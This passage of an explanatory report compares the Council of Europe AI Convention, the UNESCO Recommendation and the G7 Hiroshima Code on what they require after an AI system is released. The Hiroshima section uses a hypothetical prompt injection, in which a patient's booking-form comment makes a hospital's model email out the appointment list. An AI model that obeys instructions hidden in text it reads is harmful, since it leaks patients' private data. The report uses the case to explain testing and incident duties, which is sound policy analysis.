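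The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, can wait until they ratify to make their declarations. Parties may also amend their declarations at any time. The explanatory report states that the drafters expect Parties that chose other measures to develop their approaches as they regulate the private sector further. But Article 3 does not prevent a Party from moving from full application to voluntary measures.

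### The AI Act and its delay

The Commission proposed that the EU implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, without a separate law for the purpose. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) shows that the Commission put this in an operative article of the draft decision. The Commission argued that the Act's more detailed requirements, such as those on risk assessment, record-keeping, transparency, oversight and complaints, cover the Convention's principles "to a large extent".

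Many of the requirements this argument relies on apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring. They were due to apply in stages from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, about ten weeks after the EU ratified the Convention with a declaration based on the AI Act.

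The delay does not put the EU in breach of the Convention, because the Convention is not in force. But if it took effect on 1 March 2027, the EU would have to apply it in full nine months before the first high-risk duties began. During those months, an applicant rejected by the Frankfurt bank's model would have to rely mainly on data protection and anti-discrimination law. The EU could fairly argue that these laws are existing "measures" under the Convention. That argument would be good for privacy and equality but weaker for Article 16, on risk management. EU data protection law requires impact assessments for some risky uses of personal data, but an impact assessment is not the same as testing a model before first use and after each significant change.

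The delay also affects public bodies, to which the EU had to apply the Convention in full. Many of the Act's detailed rules for high-risk public uses, including some in welfare and justice, now start later. Other EU law and the Act's bans on certain practices apply in the meantime. But a benefits agency in an EU state could run a high-risk system through most of 2027 without meeting the requirements that the Commission had presented as the EU's main way of carrying out the Convention.

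Another mismatch between the AI Act and the Convention will remain after 2028. The Act sorts systems into risk classes, whereas the Convention applies to any activity in the AI lifecycle that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Stoyanova argues that the lack of risk classes makes the Convention more abstract but does not weaken its obligations. If she is right, some systems that are not high-risk under the Act will still need measures under the Convention, and the EU will have to find those measures elsewhere in its law. Article 27 of the Convention lets EU members apply EU rules among themselves, but they must still apply the Convention in full towards other Parties. Switzerland, for example, could ask the EU to explain the gap once both were bound.

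### The dispute over private actors

Stoyanova shows that the first public draft, from June 2022, covered AI activities by both public and private actors and offered no choice about this. It also gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and human review. In the July 2023 draft, the negotiators removed the direct regulation of private actors and most of these rights.

It is hard to establish who wanted this. The drafting group met in confidence, and in April 2025 the secretariat told Stoyanova that individual states' positions were not public. Civil-society groups blamed the United States and other non-members for weaker safeguards and for the groups' exclusion from the drafting sessions. They may be right, but the published documents are not enough to confirm it. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, defended the secrecy by arguing that delegates must be able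 to take positions without being quoted in public. The Council of Europe has negotiated treaties this way for decades, and in the 1960s it rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory papers.

The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national members of parliament, objected before the treaty was adopted. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the civil-society organisation CAIDP, records the Assembly's regret that the text did not cover public and private actors equally. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, by the Icelandic rapporteur Ævarsdóttir (2024), makes the fullest case. Her committee called the arrangement "a significant loophole" because private companies develop and deploy many AI systems. It also argued that the declarations would make the treaty's obligations less predictable, and that human rights law already requires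 states to protect people from abuses by private actors. Ævarsdóttir added that the drafting group had settled the scope at the very last stage, leaving the full negotiating committee no time for meaningful debate.

The explanatory report states that every Party has a binding duty to address private-sector risks, and that only the measures may vary. An earlier expert committee of the Council of Europe had given practical reasons for flexibility in 2020. It noted that a framework convention, with broad principles instead of detailed duties, would make states more willing to join, and it feared that detailed rules could be premature and might obstruct innovation.

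The critics are right that the declarations make the treaty less predictable, as Ukraine's shows. Whether they create a loophole depends on the state. A European government that chooses other measures is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which already requires it to protect people against certain harms by companies. Stoyanova therefore reads Article 3(1)(b) as a positive obligation to regulate private actors, even though it leaves the means open. Signatories outside Europe are not bound by that convention. The most important is the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. If it ratified the treaty and chose other measures, it could plausibly claim that voluntary company commitments were enough.

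Ævarsdóttir's committee urged all Council members to choose full application when they ratify. So far, only Norway has declared that it will, and Ukraine has declared that it will not.

### Security, defence and research

Paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 3 take three kinds of activity wholly or partly out of the Convention.

| Exclusion | What a Party may leave out | What remains covered |
|---|---|---|
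| National security, Article 3(2) | Activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | Other uses of the same system, and ordinary law enforcement where national security is not at stake |
| Research and development, Article 3(3) | Work on systems "not yet made available for use" | Testing with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence, Article 3(4) | All "matters relating to national defence" | Nothing under the Convention, though other international law still applies |

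Under the security clause, a Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to national security activities, but it may do so. According to the explanatory report, the clause covers any type of organisation, so a software company that builds a translation model for an intelligence service may benefit from it. The clause applies only as far as the activity relates to national security. If the company sells the same model to a hospital, the hospital's use remains within the treaty. Police who use face recognition to find a burglar must also follow the national rules that implement the Convention, though a state might invoke the exemption if they used the system against foreign spies.

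The national security clause rests on the understanding that security activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The explanatory report adds that any such activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and, under the applicable treaties, be necessary and proportionate. But the Convention does not name anyone who can test a government's claim that an activity concerns national security.

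The defence clause has no such conditions. Its wording comes from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit. The Convention therefore does not cover an army's use of AI to select targets, although the law of armed conflict still does.

Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted to replace the security clause with one that allowed restrictions only where AI activities were "necessary" to protect national security or defence, and to delete the separate defence clause. Under the adopted wording, an activity need only be "related to" the protection of security interests, which is easier to show. The committee's version would also have brought military uses under the treaty by default. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention a month later with neither change. The drafters could point to the limits that human rights law already places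 on security services. This is a reasonable reply for states under the European Court of Human Rights, where individuals can challenge security measures. Those limits give less protection in countries without an international court that individuals can turn to.

The research exemption applied to the imaginary company's model for writing software from January to March, while the company trained and tested it on its own computers. If the company had tried out an early version on the files of real patients, the Convention would have covered the test, even though the model was unfinished, because the test could have interfered with the patients' privacy.

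The explanatory report states that exempt research should still comply with human rights, national law and recognised standards of scientific ethics. Article 3(3) also preserves Article 25(2), under which Parties exchange relevant information, including on risks that have arisen in research. One government could therefore warn another about dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model. The Convention leaves it to national law whether the developer has to tell the government about that behaviour.

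When the company sells access in July, the exemption ends for the earlier work as well. Paragraph 34 of the explanatory report says that systems released as a result of such research must in principle comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". This matters because choices made during development can cause harm after release. Suppose the company trained its model in January on appointment records from hospitals with few elderly patients, and the model later gives such patients unsuitable times. If a Party could look only at what happened after July, it could require the hospital to correct appointments but could not deal with the training data.

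A developer that plans a release therefore has reason to keep records from the start, since a national authority may later ask how it chose its data and what its tests showed. The words "in principle" leave some flexibility, but the treaty itself supports this reading, because Article 3(3) exempts work on systems that are not yet available, and this model no longer fits that description after July.

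The text does not settle whether the exemption covers the company's internal use in April. It could argue that it had not made the model available, because nobody outside the company could reach it. A critic could reply that its engineers were already using the model to change working software, which is hardly research, and that employees are users too. If the company only ever used the model internally, it could go on claiming the exemption, because the release that brings design and development back into scope would never happen.

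### How the Parties check one another

The independent national bodies under Article 26 supervise compliance within each Party. Internationally, a Conference of the Parties, made up of the Parties' representatives, will discuss problems with the treaty, exchange information and recommend how to interpret it. The explanatory report describes these recommendations as non-binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference may also examine the effects of declarations, so other Parties could use it to ask Ukraine which measures it has taken for private companies.

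The treaty sets no timetable for meetings of the Conference of the Parties. The Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, so a single Party that keeps objecting can delay their adoption.

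Under Article 24, each Party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public and private actors. If the Convention entered into force in March 2027, the first reports would be due by March 2029. A welfare agency could therefore run a faulty ranking model for two years before its government had to tell the other Parties anything. The EU's first report could also come after the AI Act's delayed duties had begun, which would make it easier for the EU to leave out the period before they applied. The value of the reports will depend heavily on their format, which the Conference decides. If it required figures on complaints and suspended systems, the reports would reveal far more than if it asked for a list of laws.

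Ævarsdóttir's committee expected this procedure to gradually lead more Parties to cover private companies in full, through reports, peer pressure and an evolving interpretation of Article 3(1)(b). This could happen, especially if the early members are mostly European states with similar laws. But the governments on the Conference will be judging one another, and those that have chosen voluntary measures have little reason to press others for more. The adopted text also omits the committee's proposals to give national oversight bodies the power to investigate and act on complaints, and to involve national parliaments in the follow-up.

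If two Parties disagree about what the Convention requires, Article 29 obliges them to seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They may take the matter to the Conference, which can help but cannot impose a result. The treaty gives no court jurisdiction over disputes, and nobody can inspect a ministry or company, demand its documents or fine it on behalf of the Conference. The Council of Europe's convention against human trafficking has a stronger system, in which independent experts visit countries and publish their findings. A Party can leave the AI Convention by giving notice, and its withdrawal takes effect between three and four months later.

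Individuals cannot complain to the Conference. The woman whose benefit claim sat at the bottom of the agency's list would have to use her national complaint bodies and courts. If they rejected her case and she lived in a Council of Europe member state, she could apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but only for a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI Convention might help her there, because the Court regularly draws on other Council treaties when it interprets the European Convention, as Stoyanova notes. A claimant in Canada or Japan could not apply to the Court.

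## What does the UNESCO Recommendation ask governments to do after a system is released?

Many of the UNESCO Recommendation's 141 numbered paragraphs call for action after a system's release, although states apply all of them voluntarily. Most people live in countries that have not signed the Council of Europe Convention, and for many of them the Recommendation is the only one of the three instruments that their government helped adopt.

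Suppose the ambulance service in Accra, Ghana, installs a model that ranks emergency calls by urgency from their audio. Ghana belongs to UNESCO but has not signed the Convention. On a busy night, nine callers are waiting for three free ambulances, and a dispatcher has about twenty seconds to accept or change the model's ranking.

### Necessity, safety and the final decision

Paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation sets three conditions for choosing to use AI. The method should be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and it should respect human rights and the other values in the text. It should also suit its context and have "rigorous scientific foundations". The ambulance service clearly has a legitimate aim, but the last condition is harder to meet. If the supplier trained the model on American calls, its test results are weak evidence of how well it handles callers who switch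 between Twi and English while someone shouts in the background.

Public authorities should reconsider whether to use an AI system even after its release. Paragraph 57 of the Recommendation asks them to assess "existing and proposed" systems, starting with whether AI is appropriate for the task. If using a system would violate the state's human rights obligations, the state should prohibit it. This is more direct than the Convention, which requires a Party only to assess the need for a ban. However, the Recommendation is not legally binding, so it does not oblige a state such as Ghana to impose the prohibition.

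Paragraph 27, on safety and security, has no such practical test. Under it, people should avoid, prevent and eliminate unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack throughout the life cycle. No ambulance service could fully achieve this, with or without AI, because human dispatchers also misjudge calls. Paragraph 64 more realistically asks states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". Until a suitable standard exists, the service in Accra has to set its own limit on missed heart attacks.

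Under paragraph 26, "final human determination should apply" where a decision may involve life and death or is hard to reverse. Paragraph 36 leaves room for exceptions, because it states that humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems "as a rule". Paragraph 123 is stricter for medicine, where humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Ranking emergency calls is neither diagnosis nor treatment in the usual sense, so paragraphs 26 and 36 would probably apply to the service.

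The dispatcher in Accra formally makes the final decision, but someone who has twenty seconds and cannot replay the call will mostly accept the model's ranking. The Recommendation does not specify how much time, training or information a human needs for a decision to count as "final". The Convention's explanatory report at least mentions competence, training and authority. A cautious government could require a second dispatcher to listen to every call that the model ranks near the bottom.

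The UNESCO Recommendation is clearer about responsibility. Under paragraph 35, it should always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of the life cycle, to a person or an existing legal entity. Under paragraph 68, states should not give AI systems legal personality. So the ambulance service could not tell a bereaved family that the model alone was to blame. Paragraph 42 ties each actor's responsibility to its role. This is a good argument against blaming only the dispatcher when a manager set the time limit and a supplier chose the training data.

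Paragraph 26 ends with the Recommendation's best-known sentence, which states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This is weaker than a ban, because the text is voluntary and uses "should not", although Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* describes it as an explicit ban and UNESCO's own assessment tool states that the Recommendation "prohibits" these uses. The Recommendation also defines neither term, so it is unclear where social scoring begins. Suppose the ambulance service flags people who often call without an emergency, and a housing office later uses the flags to rank tenants. The housing office's use looks much more like social scoring, but the Recommendation gives no clear line between the two.

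### Notice, audit and redress

Under paragraph 38 of the UNESCO text, people should be "fully informed" whenever AI informs a decision, whereas the Convention's notice duty is limited to people who interact with an AI system. People should also be able to request an explanation. If the decision affects their rights, they should have access to the reasons and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision.

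This would help the woman whose benefit claim was at the bottom of the welfare agency's list, because someone could still move it up. It would help the ambulance caller less, because a correction the next day comes too late. Paragraph 38 also allows authorities to balance transparency against privacy, safety and security, so an ambulance service might refuse to reveal details that would let callers manipulate the ranking.

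The provisions on checking and correcting a running system are spread over several parts of the text.

| Paragraph | What should happen | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers; systems designed so that auditors can trace how they work | Not specified |
| 52 | Monitoring of algorithms, data and the people involved, especially in public services | States and companies |
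| 53 | A requirement that public authorities monitor the systems they deploy | Governments, through regulation |
| 55 | Investigation and redress of harm, with strong enforcement | States, with remedies from companies too |
| 56 | Certification, with regular monitoring and a new certificate if necessary | States, which are only "encouraged" to consider it |
| 62 | Monitoring of social and economic effects by oversight authorities, in areas such as health care, welfare and policing | States that acquire such systems |

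Paragraph 53 is the most useful of these for the ambulance service because it calls for a national rule that would bind the service. Ghana's parliament could require a monthly check of the model's rankings against what crews found on arrival. Paragraph 43 is weaker in practice because it doesn't specify who should carry out the audits, so each ministry can assume that another will.

Paragraph 55 is wider than the Convention in one respect. Its provision on redress covers "harms caused through AI systems", while the Convention's article on remedies covers violations of human rights. A family whose ambulance arrived forty minutes late would fall within paragraph 55 without showing that the delay breached a right. They would still need a claim under Ghanaian law, because no court can enforce the Recommendation.

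The supplier may well be abroad. Paragraph 54 mentions redress across borders. Under paragraph 120, developers in countries that have adopted ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries that may have none. For example, a German supplier that tests its model thoroughly for German hospitals should not send a barely tested version to Accra. This rule is sensible for states that import most of their AI, but a buyer can rely on it only by writing it into the contract.

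### The ethical impact assessment

The Recommendation asks states to introduce frameworks for impact assessments (paragraph 50) and a regulatory procedure, particularly for public authorities (paragraph 53). Two years after the Recommendation, UNESCO published a questionnaire for this purpose, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023). It is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, but public and private developers can also use it. Governments may adapt it to their own law and circumstances.

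The ambulance service would start the work before asking any supplier for an offer. The first part of the form covers the purpose of the project, the people in charge and the groups it may affect. One question is whether the buyers considered "non-algorithmic options". In Accra these might be more dispatchers or a fixed list of questions for callers. This part also checks for social scoring and mass surveillance, including whether somebody else could adapt the system for either purpose.

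The second part covers the Recommendation's principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight and sustainability. For each principle, the team describes its safeguards and then lists possible benefits and harms. One question is how the team would know if someone had corrupted the training data or manipulated the system. Another is whether accuracy differed between groups, which could reveal that the model is less accurate for callers from the north of Ghana than for callers from the capital.

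Teams rate each possible harm by gravity, from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic", and by its extent, its likelihood and how far it can be remedied. This is close to the method of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's guidance. UNESCO's form also asks teams to name in advance "the extreme cases that would warrant immediate stopping" of the system, which is more specific than anything the Convention requires. The ambulance service might write that it will return to manual dispatch if, within a week, the model ranks two confirmed cardiac arrests below minor injuries. Setting this threshold in advance is useful because, after a year of use, managers will depend on the model and be reluctant to switch it off.

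UNESCO calls the assessment form a "living document" that teams fill in during design and procurement and again after deployment, when they should revisit it "at regular intervals". For a system already in use, teams report what further testing has taken place and how often they will test in future. At later reviews, they also answer a question about how well the system has achieved its aim. The service in Accra could answer this by comparing how quickly crews reached cardiac patients before and after it introduced the model.

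Neither the tool nor the Recommendation sets an interval for revisiting the form. A team could revisit it every month or every five years and call either schedule regular. An update to the model does not automatically lead to a new assessment, although the form includes a question about whether the project adapts an earlier project and what has changed since the last assessment. If a government wants a fixed schedule, it has to set one in law or in the purchase contract.

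UNESCO acknowledges that the buyers who complete the form often lack information about a system's design, and suggests that suppliers fill in some sections, possibly as part of their bids. A supplier that wants the contract has a reason to describe its own tests favourably. The external review recommended in paragraph 53 would reduce this problem, as would publishing the completed form, which UNESCO encourages but does not require. UNESCO also allows the level of detail to vary with a project's urgency, which an ambulance service could easily use to justify a very short assessment.

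### What UNESCO membership legally requires

The content of the Recommendation is voluntary, but UNESCO's founding treaty, the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), gives member states two binding duties connected with it. Under Article IV, each member must submit a newly adopted recommendation to its "competent authorities" within one year of the end of the session that adopted it. The session that adopted the AI text ended on 24 November 2021, so the deadline was 24 November 2022. Under Article VIII, members must report on the action they have taken, at times the General Conference decides.

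Neither duty requires a change in the law. Ghana's government could give the text to the relevant ministry or to parliament, advise against doing anything and still fulfil the first duty. It could fulfil the second by reporting that it had taken no action. Under UNESCO's rules, a recommendation sets out principles and "invites" members to take legislative or other steps to apply them.

In November 2019, before the text was written, UNESCO's member states asked at the General Conference for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation". A UNESCO convention, which is a treaty, would have needed a two-thirds majority and would have bound only the states that joined it. A recommendation needs a simple majority and goes to every member state, but it is not legally binding.

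UNESCO has little power to press a state that ignores the Recommendation. Article I of its constitution forbids it to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, so it could not send an inspector to the dispatch room in Accra without Ghana's consent. A member that falls far enough behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Conference, but the constitution sets no such penalty for failing to submit a report. Disputes about the constitution can go to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration. The Court could in principle consider whether a state owed a report, but not whether its ambulance service had followed paragraph 26.

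Members' reports go to the General Conference, which may decide to consider only "analytical summaries" of them. A government's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, and a summary may leave out the details an outsider would need to check it. However, the duty to report already applies to all members, while the first national reports under the Council of Europe Convention would come in 2029 even on an optimistic timetable.

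### The United States leaves at the end of 2026

The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, after the deadline for submitting the text to national authorities had passed, and UNESCO's constitution does not specify how that deadline applies to a state that joins later. The duty to report on action taken applies to every member, including the United States until its membership ends on 31 December 2026 (U.S. State Department, 2025).

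That date comes from Article II of UNESCO's constitution, under which a notice of withdrawal given in 2025 takes effect at the end of 2026. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said she deeply regretted the decision (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025). The U.S. State Department objected, among other things, to UNESCO's focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it called a "globalist, ideological agenda". The Recommendation refers to those goals in paragraphs 9 and 31, so a government that holds this view is unlikely to promote the Recommendation at home.

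From January 2027, the United States will not have to report to UNESCO on AI. It will also have no vote at the next ordinary session of the General Conference, due later that year, where members could revise the Recommendation or change how they report on it. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) similarly argues that the country will miss future international discussions on education, culture and science.

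The American withdrawal from UNESCO changes less for American companies, which the Recommendation never bound. Ghana can still put UNESCO's questions to a supplier in California and refuse to buy if the answers are poor. A later American government could also rejoin fairly easily, since UNESCO's constitution only requires a former member to deposit a new instrument of acceptance.

### Readiness assessments and evidence of effect

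UNESCO's second tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, is for assessing governments. Paragraph 49 of the Recommendation presents it as help for "interested" states that want to know how prepared they are, including their scientific, technological, economic, legal and cultural readiness. UNESCO describes the methodology as a diagnosis of how robust and agile a country's laws, policies and institutions are in dealing with AI risks. The results are meant to guide training and other support.

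In Ghana, such an assessment might show that no public body has the power or the staff to audit the ambulance service's model, and the government could act on that finding. But the assessment would not test the model or reveal that it ranks some callers too low. The number of countries that have completed an assessment therefore measures participation, not how many AI systems became safer or even how many governments followed the advice they received.

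In the foreword to UNESCO's 2023 impact assessment, Gabriela Ramos, then an assistant director-general, called the Recommendation "unique in that it considers the entire AI lifecycle". This is no longer true, because the Convention has since taken the same approach. The claim is also about the Recommendation's design, not its results. Ramos hoped the two tools would lead to a trustworthy environment for AI, but she gave no example of a public body that had changed or stopped a system because of them. The impact assessment was new, so it was too early to expect one.

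Even a change in the law can be hard to attribute to UNESCO. Suppose Ghana completed a readiness assessment in March and passed an AI law in October. The assessment might have prompted the law, but the government might also have promised it at the last election or copied it from the EU to help its exporters. A bill that used UNESCO's wording and cited the assessment as its reason would be stronger evidence. A published impact assessment after which the ambulance service rejected a supplier would be better still, because it would show that the tool had affected a decision.

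Paragraph 131 of the Recommendation proposes a method for evaluating AI ethics policies before and after they take effect, and paragraph 133 calls for indicators and continuous assessment. But member states are to monitor their own policies, and UNESCO, which wrote the tools and helps governments use them, is also to collect and publish information on progress. Both have reasons to report success. Their reports can show that an assessment took place or that a ministry issued new guidance, but outside researchers with access to the service's records would need to determine whether callers or claimants were better off.

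### Is the text too general to guide deployment?

The UNESCO Recommendation sets no error rate or testing schedule and does not define mass surveillance. Its paragraphs on museums, endangered languages and women's careers in science matter, but they do not help a manager in Accra decide whether to keep a model running. Paragraph 11 states that the principles may conflict and leaves conflicts to be resolved case by case. Critics can fairly say that two services could treat callers in opposite ways and both claim to follow the Recommendation.

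UNESCO has reasonable answers to part of this. In paragraph 2 it declined to adopt a single definition of AI because the technology would change. ChatGPT appeared a year after the Recommendation was adopted, and the provisions on human oversight and redress apply to language models without amendment. In paragraph 49 UNESCO recognises that its members differ widely in money, skills and institutions. A detailed testing regime written for Germany might be useless in a country with no laboratory to run the tests.

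The better argument for the Recommendation is its reach. Ghana, India and China are outside the Convention, and the Hiroshima Code is addressed to developers of advanced systems, not to the ambulance services and ministries that use them. The Recommendation gives public bodies in those countries expectations that their own governments have already accepted. An official who wants an audit can cite it to a minister who thinks audits are unnecessary. But governments accepted these expectations partly because doing so required so little of them, and the 193 that adopted the text do not necessarily apply it.

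The generality of the principles also matters less when a buyer turns them into contract terms, which the impact assessment encourages. The ambulance service could require its supplier to announce every update thirty days in advance, keep the rankings for two years and pay for an independent test of the model on Ghanaian calls. If the supplier then changed the model without notice, the service could sue for breach of contract. The service would have to write those terms itself, though, because UNESCO's form contains questions but doesn't set figures such as notice periods.

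## What does the Hiroshima Code ask of developers after release, and what have they reported?

The Hiroshima Code is for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, which may include suppliers to buyers like the ambulance service. Seven of its eleven actions affect what a developer should do once customers are using its model. The G7 had the OECD set up a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the Code.

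Suppose the imaginary company with the model for writing software has endorsed the Code. In July it sold a hospital access to the model, and the hospital connected it to its appointment system. In September a patient uses the comments box on the booking form to tell the system to email her the full list of that day's appointments, and the model sends it. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction hidden in text that it should only have read.

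### Testing before and after release

Under Action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and throughout deployment. The G7 recommends combining testing methods, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Some of the testers should be independent outsiders. Testing should take place in secure environments and at "several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle". Developers should also try to keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable, which would help anyone investigating a failure, such as a model following instructions it read in a booking form.

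The G7's list of risks for this testing is quite concrete:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for people outside governments
- the discovery and use of weaknesses in other people's software
- harm to health or safety through the tools a system can use, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
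- bias, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city, a community or a whole field of activity

The mention of tool use matters most for the hospital. Tests in a chat window would show whether the model writes bad code, but not whether it will email an appointment list when a stranger tells it to. The company could find that out only by testing the model with access to a mailbox and a calendar. The Code's "several checkpoints" could include such a test, but the only one it specifies is before deployment and placement on the market. It does not call for a new test when a customer connects the model to new tools or when the developer updates it.

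Action 1 may also have applied in April, when the company's engineers were already using the model on the company's own code. The Code mentions "deployment" and "placement on the market" separately, which suggests that a developer can deploy a model without selling it. If so, the company should have tested the model before April, not just before July. But the Code defines neither term, so the company could argue that a trial among its own staff was still development.

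### When something goes wrong after release

Under the heading of Action 2, developers should identify and mitigate vulnerabilities after deployment, but they need to do the same for incidents and patterns of misuse only "where appropriate". At the hospital, the vulnerability is that the model follows instructions in a booking form, and the incident is that the patient received a copy of the appointment list. The company should clearly fix the vulnerability, but has more freedom to decide what to do about the leak.

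The company should also have ways for outsiders to report problems, and the Code encourages it to keep records of the incidents they report. The company may first learn of the leak from such a report, because monitoring a customer's use is difficult. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company could in principle examine every request, but the hospital may have forbidden this to protect its patients. If the company had published the model's weights, the hospital could run the model on its own machines, where the company could not see the requests. The Code does not adjust Action 2 for either situation.

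Under Action 3, developers should inform customers and the public by publishing a transparency report for every "new significant release" and keeping it up to date. The report should cover the safety evaluations, the limits of the model's performance, the model's effects on society and the results of red-teaming, and be clear enough for deployers and users to understand. If the company knew in July that its model was prone to prompt injection, the hospital should have been able to read about it before connecting the appointment system. After September, the company should revise the report.

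Under Action 4, the company should share information about risks with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers. The G7 mentions dangerous capabilities, "intended or unintended", and attempts to get around safeguards. This is sensible because a trick that works on one company's model may well work on another's. But the Code asks developers to share such information "as appropriate" and to protect intellectual property, so the company could warn its competitors within a day or wait until it has a fix. Waiting to publish is sometimes right, since details of an unfixed weakness also help attackers. A confidential warning to other developers would carry less risk, but the Code has no separate rules for public and confidential reports.

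### Risk policies, model weights and labels

Under Action 5, organisations "are expected to" establish and disclose their policies for governing AI and managing its risks, which is firmer than the Code's usual encouragement. They should also update these policies regularly and train their staff to follow them. The company could therefore have a policy on who can suspend a customer's access after a leak, and the hospital could ask to see it, but Action 5 does not require the company's policies to cover this.

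Under Action 6, developers should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, assess cybersecurity risks and review their defences regularly. They should also have a programme for detecting insiders who might steal or leak the weights, consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. These measures support the others, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The G7 refers to "unsanctioned release", so Action 6 does not stop a developer from choosing to publish its weights.

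Action 7 covers watermarks and other ways to recognise AI-generated content, where technically feasible. The data attached to the content should identify the service or model that made it but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to offer tools that let people check whether a picture or text came from their system. The remaining four actions concern research on risks, projects for goals such as health and education, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

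### Thresholds, deadlines and authorities

The Code's strongest restriction, in its introduction, is that organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that weaken democratic values, particularly harm people or communities, help terrorists or criminals, or create "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights. The G7 calls such conduct "not acceptable". Because the restriction covers development as well as deployment, a company could in principle breach it before releasing anything. But the G7 does not define a substantial risk, and each company judges for itself whether its plans create one.

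A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, usually measured by tests, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Setting one would leave the developer less discretion in this decision. Suppose the company's tests show that its model helps beginners find weaknesses in hospital software twice as fast as they could without it. Under the Code, the company should look for this ability and reduce the risk in a way "commensurate" with its size, but the Code doesn't define how much help is too much. The company could add a filter and release the model, or withhold it, and claim to follow the Code either way.

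Anthropic, an American developer of frontier models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a month before the G7 adopted the Code in October 2023. The policy requires stronger security and other safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds. Because the idea was new and the G7 had started the Hiroshima process only in May, its members would have found it hard to agree on numerical thresholds by October. They also meant the Code only as a stopgap.

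The Code sets no deadlines for reporting an incident, fixing a weakness or updating a risk policy. Companies should share information with "relevant public authorities", but the Code doesn't name any. A company could choose a data protection office, a cybersecurity agency or a health ministry, or tell nobody if it decided that telling an authority was not appropriate. Some binding laws are stricter on these points, but endorsing the Code does not commit a company to their deadlines.

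### The principles for all AI actors

The hospital did not develop the model, so the Code's actions do not apply to it. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* fill this gap, at least on paper, by repeating the headings of the Code's eleven actions almost word for word and applying them to everyone involved with advanced AI systems "when and as relevant and appropriate". The G7 accepts that only developers can carry out some of the actions. A hospital cannot red-team a model during training, but it can watch for misuse after deployment, control who has access to the system and report incidents.

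The principles do not divide these tasks between developer and deployer. The hospital could have prevented the leak by denying the model permission to send email, and the company might have prevented it by training the model to ignore instructions in booking forms. Both should mitigate vulnerabilities under the second principle, so each could reasonably expect the other to act. A contract could assign the tasks, but the G7 does not recommend one.

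Under the twelfth principle, which has no counterpart in the Code, all AI actors should promote "trustworthy and responsible use" of advanced AI systems. The explanation is mostly about education. People should look for ways to improve their own and others' digital skills, training and awareness of risks. The G7 also encourages all relevant actors to share information about new risks and weaknesses. The hospital should therefore teach its clerks what prompt injection is and tell the company about the leak. However, the principle contains no rules for how to use a system, such as which actions a clerk must approve.

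### From the pilot to the first reports

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD for the promised monitoring tools. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes a trial of a draft questionnaire that ran from 9 July to 6 September. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. After the trial, the OECD planned to shorten the questionnaire, compare it with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, and build an online form.

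The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* opened on 7 February 2025. It has 39 questions in seven sections, each linked to particular actions in the Code. One question concerns vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse "including after the deployment of advanced AI systems". Others cover whether organisations keep records of their response to incidents and how they tell other people about those incidents. Most answers are free text of any length.

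Nineteen organisations appeared in the first publication that spring. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. This variety made the first round look open, but a school and a developer of frontier models have little in common to compare.

For this version, the OECD required organisations to answer every question and complete the form again at least every twelve months. It could ask for extra submissions between reports, or for supporting information that it would not publish. Its staff would check that an organisation came from an eligible country, had answered all the questions and had provided working links. They would not "assess or verify the substance" of the answers, such as a company's claim that it monitored its model around the clock.

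### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

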